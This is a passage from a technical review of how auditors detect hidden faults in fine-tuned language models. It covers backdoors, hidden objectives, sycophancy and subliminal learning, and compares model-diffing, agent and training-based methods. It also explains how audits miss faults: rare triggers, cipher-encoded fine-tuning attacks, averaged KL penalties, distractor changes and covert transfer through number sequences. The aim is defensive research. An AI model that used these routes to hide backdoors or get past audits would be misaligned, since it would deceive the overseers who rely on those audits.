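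The substitute fails when the instruction does not change the behaviour. If the model is just as likely to write "brilliant" after being told to be accurate, the difference is zero and there is nothing to amplify. A backdoor that instructions don't affect could therefore go undetected, and so could flattery that the model does not treat as unsafe. Using the original model avoids this problem because it never had the fine-tuning.

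### Comparing the models' answers

An auditor without access to logits can compare what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests two ways of doing this on 1,000 real chatbot prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers group the lists into general hypotheses. In the second, the researchers run both sets of answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and look for features active more often in one set.

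Both methods worked on a model trained to give risky financial advice. The language model generated the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis was relevant to only 3.4 per cent of new prompts, but it identified the right model every time. The same method also detected that answers had become shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Neither method found the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both detected only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and occasional repetition. On closer inspection, the researchers found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers. Few of the prompts were suited to revealing the assumption, and even on those it affected the answers only rarely and inconsistently.

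With full token probabilities, an auditor could test for this assumption without waiting for the model to write it. For example, the auditor could compare the probabilities of "woman" and "man" in both models after the words "Since you are a". But the auditor would have to think of gender first. They might get the idea from Diff Mining if words such as "she" had become more likely in general text, although the researchers did not test this.

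The researchers tried one per-token method, which uses KL divergence to find the tokens where the two models disagree most. Most of the disagreements it found concerned formatting. The researchers suspect that token-level methods may be inherently poor at producing abstract descriptions of behaviour. Formatting changes are still real differences between models. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But safety auditors are usually looking for other kinds of change, and ranking tokens by size of divergence cannot separate those from changes in formatting.

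An agent that questions both models can follow up on what it notices. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that such agents did better than agents with access to only one model when the change was subtle. On a model trained to have a secret behaviour, they found differences from the original model but not the secret behaviour itself. The researchers attribute this to the test model rather than the agents. That may be right, but a real model could also fail to show its secret behaviour during an audit, and the auditor would miss it.

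### Auditing fine-tuning jobs

A company that sells fine-tuning can read the customer's training data, which gives it a big advantage over an outside auditor. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent for this situation that gives each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times. Including harmless jobs allowed them to measure false alarms, which AuditBench does not measure.

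The attacks were designed to get past filters that check one training example at a time. In one, all the harmful examples were in a cipher, and the fine-tuned model answered harmful questions only in that cipher. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, learned the cipher from the training data, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and decoded the harmful reply. Another attack was a backdoor that made a model write insecure code after a trigger.

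The table shows the share of audits that detected an attack when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of audits of harmless jobs.

| Tools | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Do both | 20.3% |
| Do both, and run a safety benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

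Comparing the two models' answers was almost useless by itself, because the agent did not know the cipher or trigger that would bring out the difference. It learned what to ask from the training data. Per-token comparison might give similar clues to auditors who do not have that data, by listing the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. Egler and colleagues suggested model diffing as future work but did not try it.

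The detection rates are less precise than they look because only 100 audits were of harmless jobs, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one audit. At that rate, removing only the agent's ability to run code cut detection from 56.2 to 4.2 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, detection was almost the same with and without it, at 60.1 and 59.5 per cent. A few high scores for harmless jobs probably explain most of the drop at 1 per cent. The 100 audits also covered only five models, too few to show how often the agent would flag a typical customer.

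Some false alarms were reasonable. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests instead of refusing them, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The company might want to know about this even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

Combining several audits raised the detection rate. Single audits that used only the training data and questions to both models detected 5.6 per cent of attacks. When a second agent reviewed ten such audits, it detected 49.4 per cent with no false alarms.

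### Training the model a little further

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, take a different approach. They fine-tune the suspect on obvious examples of a behaviour but update only a small, random fraction p of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it openly with fewer parameters than a model that does not. They compare the result with full training:

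R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all parameters.

If a judge scores the behaviour at 4 after training 5 per cent of the parameters and at 8 after training all of them, R is 4/8, or 0.5. The auditor then compares the suspect's R with that of a control model, or with the suspect's own R for unrelated behaviours. The fraction of parameters trained has to be large enough for a model to learn something, but not so large that every model learns the behaviour.

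The researchers first trained five pairs of small models, each with one model that had a hidden behaviour and one control. One of the behaviours was sycophancy, in which the model ignored flaws in the user's reasoning only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. Using ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 responses each, the researchers could not distinguish the models from their controls. After training on 5 per cent of the parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more than its control did.

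The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B, most clearly when the researchers trained 10 to 20 per cent of the adapter's parameters. All seven had been trained on transcripts and then with KTO, the combination on which AuditBench's tools did worst in the Llama versions. The researchers' training examples were related to the planted behaviour but did not match it exactly, so an approximate guess at the behaviour can be enough. For example, the examples for the model that opposes AI regulation were dismissive of internal safety checks and in favour of deploying powerful models rapidly. But the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, and the seven behaviours did not include flattery or deference.

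They also tried the method on behaviours nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours.

Kane and colleagues do not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. A natural baseline would be the log-ratio of the same example responses before any further training. If the suspect already gave blatantly sycophantic answers a higher probability than the control did, the auditor could skip the training runs. If the log-ratios were equal but the suspect still learned faster, that would be a good reason to use the method that requires training.

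Both approaches require the auditor to name a behaviour to test. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, try to avoid this requirement when looking for hidden biases towards certain brands, people or viewpoints. They train a prefix, a block of stored internal values that acts like an invisible prompt, to capture how the suspect model's outputs differ from the original's. This amplifies the bias until it appears in the generated text.

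### Results by type of fault

Per-token comparison is fairly easy to test directly with AuditBench. Researchers could give its agent a Diff Mining list or a set of amplified responses, run the agent 16 times on each model, and compare the results with those from chat alone. The transcript-trained models would be the most informative, because the existing tools add little on them. The test should also include models fine-tuned on harmless conversations, to measure false alarms.

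The table summarises the evidence for each type of fault. The last column gives questions that none of these works tests directly.

| Fault | Per-token comparison | Other methods | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | Amplification made the phrase of Goodfire's sleeper agent about 100 times as common without its trigger; Diff Mining ranked a telltale word first or second for three of five other backdoors | With the training data, the agent of Egler and colleagues could identify a trigger | How often a comparison finds unknown backdoors across many models, including clean ones |
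| Hidden objectives | Adversarial decoding matched weight truncation on AuditBench; Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of 52 biases | Three of four human teams found one objective; AuditBench's agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat and 58.0% with the best tool | Whether token lists help an agent, especially on transcript-trained models |
| Implanted facts | Contrastive Decoding Diffing scored at least 4 out of 5 on 16 of 20 models | The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same 20 models | Whether the methods recover facts that a model learned from conversations |
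| Sycophancy | Adversarial decoding covered AuditBench's flattery and deference models, but the result is for all 14 behaviours together | Chat reliably found flattery, but found deference in only 17 of 64 runs; limited-parameter fine-tuning separated one sycophantic model from its control | Whether log-ratios or token lists reveal sycophancy to an auditor who is not already looking for it |

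## Why a clean result does not clear a model

An audit can miss a serious fault in a model. The value of a clean result depends on which faults the audit could have found.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in a million. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1 per cent.

If one prompt in a million triggers a backdoor, an auditor would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. Average divergence would not reveal the backdoor either. Even if it changes triggered responses by an enormous 20 nats, it adds only 20 / 1,000,000, or 0.00002 nats, to the average per response. If the log-ratios of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10,000 responses has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is 1,500 times the backdoor's contribution.

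Even if one triggered prompt got into the sample, it would raise the average by only 0.002 nats. But its log-ratio of 20 would be far outside the usual range, so an auditor should always look at the most extreme responses as well as the average.

One in a million also overestimates the auditor's chance of hitting the trigger. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and an attacker with the same vocabulary of 49,152 tokens can choose from about 6 quintillion sequences of that length. Triggers that depend on a topic are easier to hit. Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoors that respond to classical music and to Elon Musk, and a varied set of prompts could easily include both.

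Without the trigger, an auditor can detect a backdoor only if it leaks into the model's predictions on ordinary text. Even then, the model's responses to clean prompts may show no sign of it. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models mentioned whales in 94 per cent of its responses to triggered prompts and in none of its responses to clean ones. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first, because training had slightly raised the word's probability in ordinary text. But a better-trained backdoor might not leak at all.

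Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that a model trained against a known detector may evade it. Khilar notes that, in theory, someone who constructs a network's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The proofs of this do not cover backdoors installed by ordinary fine-tuning.

An auditor who has the weights can examine them too, since they contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger appears. Khilar's method needs no prompts, and its top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J++-lens to translate weight differences into words, and a telltale word was among the first ten in 11 of 12 tests, though in one of these a matched control gave an equally strong result. However, backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data in these tests. If an attacker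 hid a few examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest parts of the weight difference would probably reflect the legitimate training. Weight comparisons also have blind spots, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using them alongside comparisons of outputs or activations.

### Many small shifts

A common behaviour can also be hard to see at any single token. Suppose a reply contains 100 places where the model chooses between a warmer and a cooler word. The reference model picks each equally often, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the warmer word to 55 per cent. The warmer word's log-ratio is only 0.095, and each choice adds 0.005 nats to the divergence. But the share of replies with at least 60 warm words rises from about 3 to 18 per cent, which users could well notice.

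None of these words would make a list of the most-raised tokens, because noise alone can produce larger rises.

The auditor can detect small changes by adding them up before looking for large ones. To do this, the auditor can write two replies to the same prompt, one warm and one cool, and compare their total log-ratios. In this example, a reply with the warmer word in every place and one with the cooler word in every place differ by 20 nats. The auditor has to think of testing for warmth, but doesn't have to think of any particular word. Using several pairs of replies with different wordings would make the result less likely to depend on something else, such as length.

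Sycophancy may also be spread thinly through the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies OLMo 3 7B, an open model that became sycophantic when it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers used a method that traces behaviour back to training examples to select up to 60,000 examples for removal. Removing them had little effect on sycophancy, although the same approach worked well on other behaviours. This is a reason not to expect a single telltale word or example, but it does not prove that the changes to individual tokens were small.

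### Ordinary data and KL penalties

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace on web text, as the dilution experiments showed, but the model may still give bad advice when someone asks about baking.

If the training data was mixed, the log-ratios can still be large in conversations about baking. An auditor who suspects this should rely less on web text and more on prompts covering many subjects and kinds of user.

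A KL penalty during training is no guarantee of safety either, because it limits an average. If the average divergence over all prompts is at most κ, the divergence on a kind of prompt that makes up a share q of them can be as high as

KL on those prompts ≤ κ / q.

If κ is 0.1 nats, a group that makes up half of all prompts can diverge by at most 0.2 nats on average. But for a trigger that appears once in a million prompts, the limit is 100,000 nats, which is too high to constrain how the model responds to it.

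In reinforcement learning, the penalty also applies within each prompt, so a large change must increase the reward on that prompt enough to offset the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no response's log-ratio can exceed 10 at the optimum. A response that the reference model would write once in 100,000 times could still rise to a probability of 18 per cent if it received a reward of 1 and all other responses received 0.

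Even this limit disappears if the reward model has occasional huge errors. Suppose it wrongly gives a reward of 1,000 to a response with a reference probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds 1 to the average reward but only about 0.0013 to the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues more generally that KL penalties do not solve the problem of heavy-tailed reward errors, whose extreme values are not rare enough to ignore.

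A developer's statement that its model's average divergence from the base model stayed small is therefore weak evidence about rare behaviour. An auditor should ask for the divergence on each kind of prompt and for the responses with the largest log-ratios.

### Conspicuous harmless changes

A large harmless change can hide a smaller harmful one. For example, tax terms could push "absolutely" off a Diff Mining list even if fine-tuning had doubled that word's probability, unless the reference model already used those terms.

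Such distractors can also mislead the person or agent who interprets the results. "The model learned tax law" is a true explanation of a list full of tax terms, and it is tempting to stop there. One way to check is to give the explanation to the reference model as an instruction and measure how much divergence remains:

unexplained share = KL(F‖R with the instruction) / KL(F‖R).

Suppose that instructing the base model to answer as a tax specialist reduces the divergence from 0.40 to 0.08 nats on tax questions, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on requests for opinions. The instruction would then account for 80 per cent of the change on tax questions and almost none of it on opinions, so the auditor should look at opinions next. Some divergence will always remain, because an instruction cannot reproduce everything that training does, so comparing kinds of prompt is more informative than either figure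 alone.

### Faults that the reference model shares

A comparison cannot reveal a fault that both models have to the same degree. If the reference model already writes "brilliant" 10 per cent of the time and fine-tuning leaves this unchanged, the log-ratio is zero even if the praise is undeserved.

Suppose a company fine-tuned the finished OLMo 3 7B on tax questions. An auditor who used the finished model as the reference would find no increase in sycophancy, because the model had already learned sycophancy in preference training. The checkpoint from before preference training would be a better reference for finding it. An auditor can go back further, one stage at a time, but has no earlier checkpoint to use for finding faults from the original pretraining.

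Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the reference model is benign, as most work on model diffing does, at least implicitly. An auditor should test that assumption by running the same behavioural tests on the reference and fine-tuned models and reporting both results. If both models agree with 60 out of 200 false tax rules, the auditor can rule out fine-tuning as the cause, but users still get bad advice.

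### Subliminal learning

Even an auditor who can read the training data may not find what the model comparison missed. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an example. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining answers without the instruction. The student often comes to prefer owls.

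Nobody reading those numbers would suspect that they had anything to do with owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) warns that standard checks of training data would not catch the signal.

Training on number sequences can pass on a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Student models then trained on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names. The rate was 20.2 per cent for female names that had not appeared in the teachers' training.

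Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry much more information than the numbers it wrote. Training on the written numbers alone took 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues show that a dataset can look harmless and still teach a conditional behaviour, but they do not claim that this happens in commercial training.

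#### The tokens that carry the signal

One early explanation was token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persists without the entangled tokens. They traced it to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats might write nearly all the same numbers but differ on whether 654 or 571 comes next.

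Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* how such positions could teach a preference. The instruction given to the teacher acts roughly like a fixed vector added to its activations. Fine-tuning teaches the student a similar vector because that helps it predict the teacher's numbers, and the vector also affects what the student says about animals. When the researchers reset the student's activations to the base model's values along the vector's direction, more than half of the new preference disappeared.

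Steering the base model also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could bring out tended to be the ones that students learned from numbers, with a correlation of 0.75. The four animals that did not respond to steering did not transfer. One vector seems less likely to explain everything Dubiński and colleagues found, since some of the skills their students learned generalised better than a single steering vector could.

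#### Predicting the effect from the data

If an auditor suspects a particular trait, log-probabilities can test for it before any training. The auditor writes an instruction s that describes the trait and measures how much it helps the base model R predict the dataset:

gain(s) = Σ [log R(y | x, s) − log R(y | x)], summed over all prompts x and responses y.

A positive gain means the data looks more like the output of a model with that instruction. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the instruction with the highest gain, so the auditor does not have to guess the trait. They prove that, with enough unfiltered data, the teacher's own instruction has the highest possible gain.

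Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

1. It replaces the written instruction with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the base model predicts the data well.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its instruction in words.
3. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

Teacher models instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls generated number sequences, and 18 of the 20 instructions recovered from those sequences named the right animal. Seven methods that searched for text without the second step never named it. The recovered instructions closed about three quarters of the gap in prediction between using no instruction and using the teacher's own.

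SALVE also worked on sycophancy. Hu and colleagues took an existing dataset of 740,000 preference pairs and selected the 25,000 that a sycophantic instruction made most attractive to a model. These pairs appear unrelated to sycophancy, but training on them increased it. For almost all the models they tried, at least one of three searches produced an instruction that let another language model identify the hidden trait. Searches on random pairs almost never did.

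The instructions SALVE recovers can contain invented details, such as a remark about carbs in one of the sycophantic instructions. A single instruction may also describe only the most prominent effect of a dataset, so distractors are a problem here too. SALVE also recovered traits from data that left the student almost unchanged, so a positive result shows only that the data could teach a trait, not that a model learned it.

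What a model learns depends heavily on how the developer trains it. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time when they trained the smallest possible low-rank adapter, and 3 per cent when they trained all the weights. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Penalties meant to keep the student close to its starting point often strengthened the transfer, including the KL penalty in their experiments with preference pairs.

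The effect is not universal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from instructed teachers in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt in the test differs from the one in training. A model could therefore pass a test under one system prompt and fail it under another, so auditors should test with the system prompts that the developer used in training and those that customers will use.

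Direct questions can miss the preference as well. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the name of the model, when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. The researchers also measured the probability of the animal after openings such as "My favorite animal is the". This probability can rise before the animal appears in sampled answers. Diff Mining found "cats" in a similar model without such an opening. It is not known whether it would also find the French backdoor.

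### Whether the test models are too easy

Most evidence that these audits work comes from model organisms, so it matters whether those models resemble models fine-tuned for ordinary use. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* argues that many do not, because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern with 61 model organisms. The models had learned false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. How easily the habit could be read from the activations still varied greatly. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original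 preference training instead of adding it afterwards, and generally harder still when the model had learned it from another model's answers.

Narrow training can also make an audit harder by damaging a model's general abilities, as Wang, Bau and Wallace point out in *How to train your model organism* (2026). One released model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so it could not explain its decisions to an auditor. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' three families of habits, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against routinely mixing chat data into the training, which can itself damage the model, and suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones. Sheshadri and colleagues made their models harder to audit by training them not to confess.

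The reply is convincing about damaged models, but it does not show that existing tests are realistic. A correlation across 19 small models could have other causes, and an undamaged model can still have an unusually obvious habit. The dispute is also mainly about tools that read activations. None of Szablewski and colleagues' four main methods compares output probabilities, so log-ratios might hold up better or worse.

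How much a clean result lowers the chance of a fault depends on how often the audit detects faults in models like the one being audited. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a fault, and the audit raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound models. If the audit detects 90 per cent of faults, a clean result reduces the chance of a fault to 1.1 per cent. If it detects 90 per cent in narrow model organisms but only 30 per cent in realistic models, a clean result on a realistic model reduces the chance only to 7.3 per cent.

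Auditors can estimate the detection rate for a particular case by planting the fault they are worried about. For the tax-law model, they could train twenty copies of the reference model on clean tax questions mixed with a few flattering answers, check that the copies flatter users, and give them to a colleague who does not know what to look for. If the colleague finds the flattery in eighteen of them, a clean result on the company's model is good evidence that it has not learned to flatter in the same way. The auditors would have to repeat the test with a planted backdoor before they could count a clean result as evidence against one.
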